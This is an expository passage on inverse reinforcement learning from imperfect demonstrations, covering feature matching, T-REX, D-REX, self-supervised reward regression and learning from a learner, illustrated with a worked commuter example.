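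A learner whose feature totals match the expert's gets the same return as the expert under every choice of weights, including the true one. The derivation doesn't assume that the expert acts optimally.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm searches for the weights under which the expert beats all the policies trained so far by the largest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and repeats. It stops when no weights of length at most 1 give a margin above $\epsilon$. Some mixture of the trained policies then performs within $\epsilon$ of the expert. With $k$ features, this takes at most on the order of $k/((1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2)$ rounds, up to a logarithmic factor. They don't claim that the weights from the last round are the expert's.

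In their driving simulator, one demonstrator hit as many other cars as possible, and the learner copied that style as readily as a careful one. Likewise, a learner that matches the short-sighted commuter's 5 minutes on foot and 36 discounted minutes in a vehicle gets −41, as she does, when it could have had −28. The guarantee also requires the features to include everything the reward depends on, so matching her minutes isn't enough if she also cares about crowding.

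### Learning from rankings

To do better than the expert, a learner needs to know in which direction "better" lies. Rankings provide this. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network $\hat r$ so that, for each pair in which trajectory $j$ ranks above trajectory $i$, the probability

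$$\frac{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}{\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_i}\hat r(s)+\exp\sum_{s\in\tau_j}\hat r(s)}$$

is as high as possible. No demonstration has to be good, as long as the ranking is mostly right.

A learner can outperform all its teachers, as three of the commuter's colleagues illustrate. In discounted minutes, the first walks for 59, the second walks for 5 and rides for 36, and the third walks for 25 and rides for 9. Someone ranks them from worst to best in that order. If each minute on foot reduces the reward by $w$ and each minute in a vehicle reduces it by $v$, the ranking implies $0.67v<w<1.35v$. For all such values, the commuter's original route, with 10 minutes on foot and 18 on the train, has a higher reward than all three colleagues' routes, although none of them took it.

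Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots and eight Atari games, using demonstrations from partly trained agents ranked by their true scores. In seven of the games, an agent trained on the learned reward beat the best demonstration, often by a factor of two or more. In the eighth, Hero, the agent scored zero. These rankings came from true scores, but a human ranker who shares the demonstrator's short-sightedness would rank the demonstrator's mistakes above better choices.

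D-REX, from Brown, Goo and Niekum's *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019), needs no ranker. It clones the demonstrator's policy, makes the clone act randomly more and more often, and assumes that more noise means worse behaviour. That assumption is reasonable for an expert who makes only occasional slips, but it can fail when the error is systematic. Suppose a clone of the short-sighted commuter takes the train whenever noise sends it to the station. Its return is −41 without noise and −41.7 when half its actions are random, but it rises to −41.25 when all of them are, because random choices at the office are better than the clone's own.

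In *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), Chen, Paleja and Gombolay argued that the pairwise formula misrepresents how performance falls with noise. They fitted that decline directly and reported that their learned reward had a correlation of about 0.95 with the true reward, compared with about 0.75 for earlier methods. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Tien and colleagues showed that a learned reward can predict rankings well and still produce bad behaviour, because it relies on features that only coincide with success in the data.

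### Learning from someone who is still learning

A demonstrator's progress also gives a direction. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, assume that the observer sees a policy $\pi_1$ and then an improved policy $\pi_2$, neither of which has to be optimal. They model the improvement as a softmax step, in which $\pi_2$ takes each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its soft value under $\pi_1$. At temperature 1, up to shaping, the reward is then

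$$r(s,a)=\log\pi_2(a\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot\mid s')\big)\Big].$$

The learner derived $\pi_2$ from the values of a worse policy, and the second term corrects for this. Once the learner stops improving, the two policies are equal, so the term is zero and the formula gives the reward for a softmax expert.

Suppose the commuter, with her table divided by 10, is new in town and chooses at random everywhere. After one improvement step, she goes to the station 85% of the time. The formula gives a total of −0.33 for the train route and −1.63 for the bus route, a difference of 1.3, exactly as in the true table. Treating her second policy as that of a softmax expert who had finished learning would give a difference of 1.58.

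In gridworlds and simulated robot tasks, Jacq and colleagues found that an agent trained on the recovered reward could outperform the learner it had watched. Real learners don't improve by exact softmax steps, so *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) instead assumes that each update follows the gradient of the learner's return. Both methods rely on the learner improving by the reward and discount factor that the observer has in mind. With practice, a newcomer who plans with a discount factor of 0.2 learns to take the bus, which is an improvement by her own standard.
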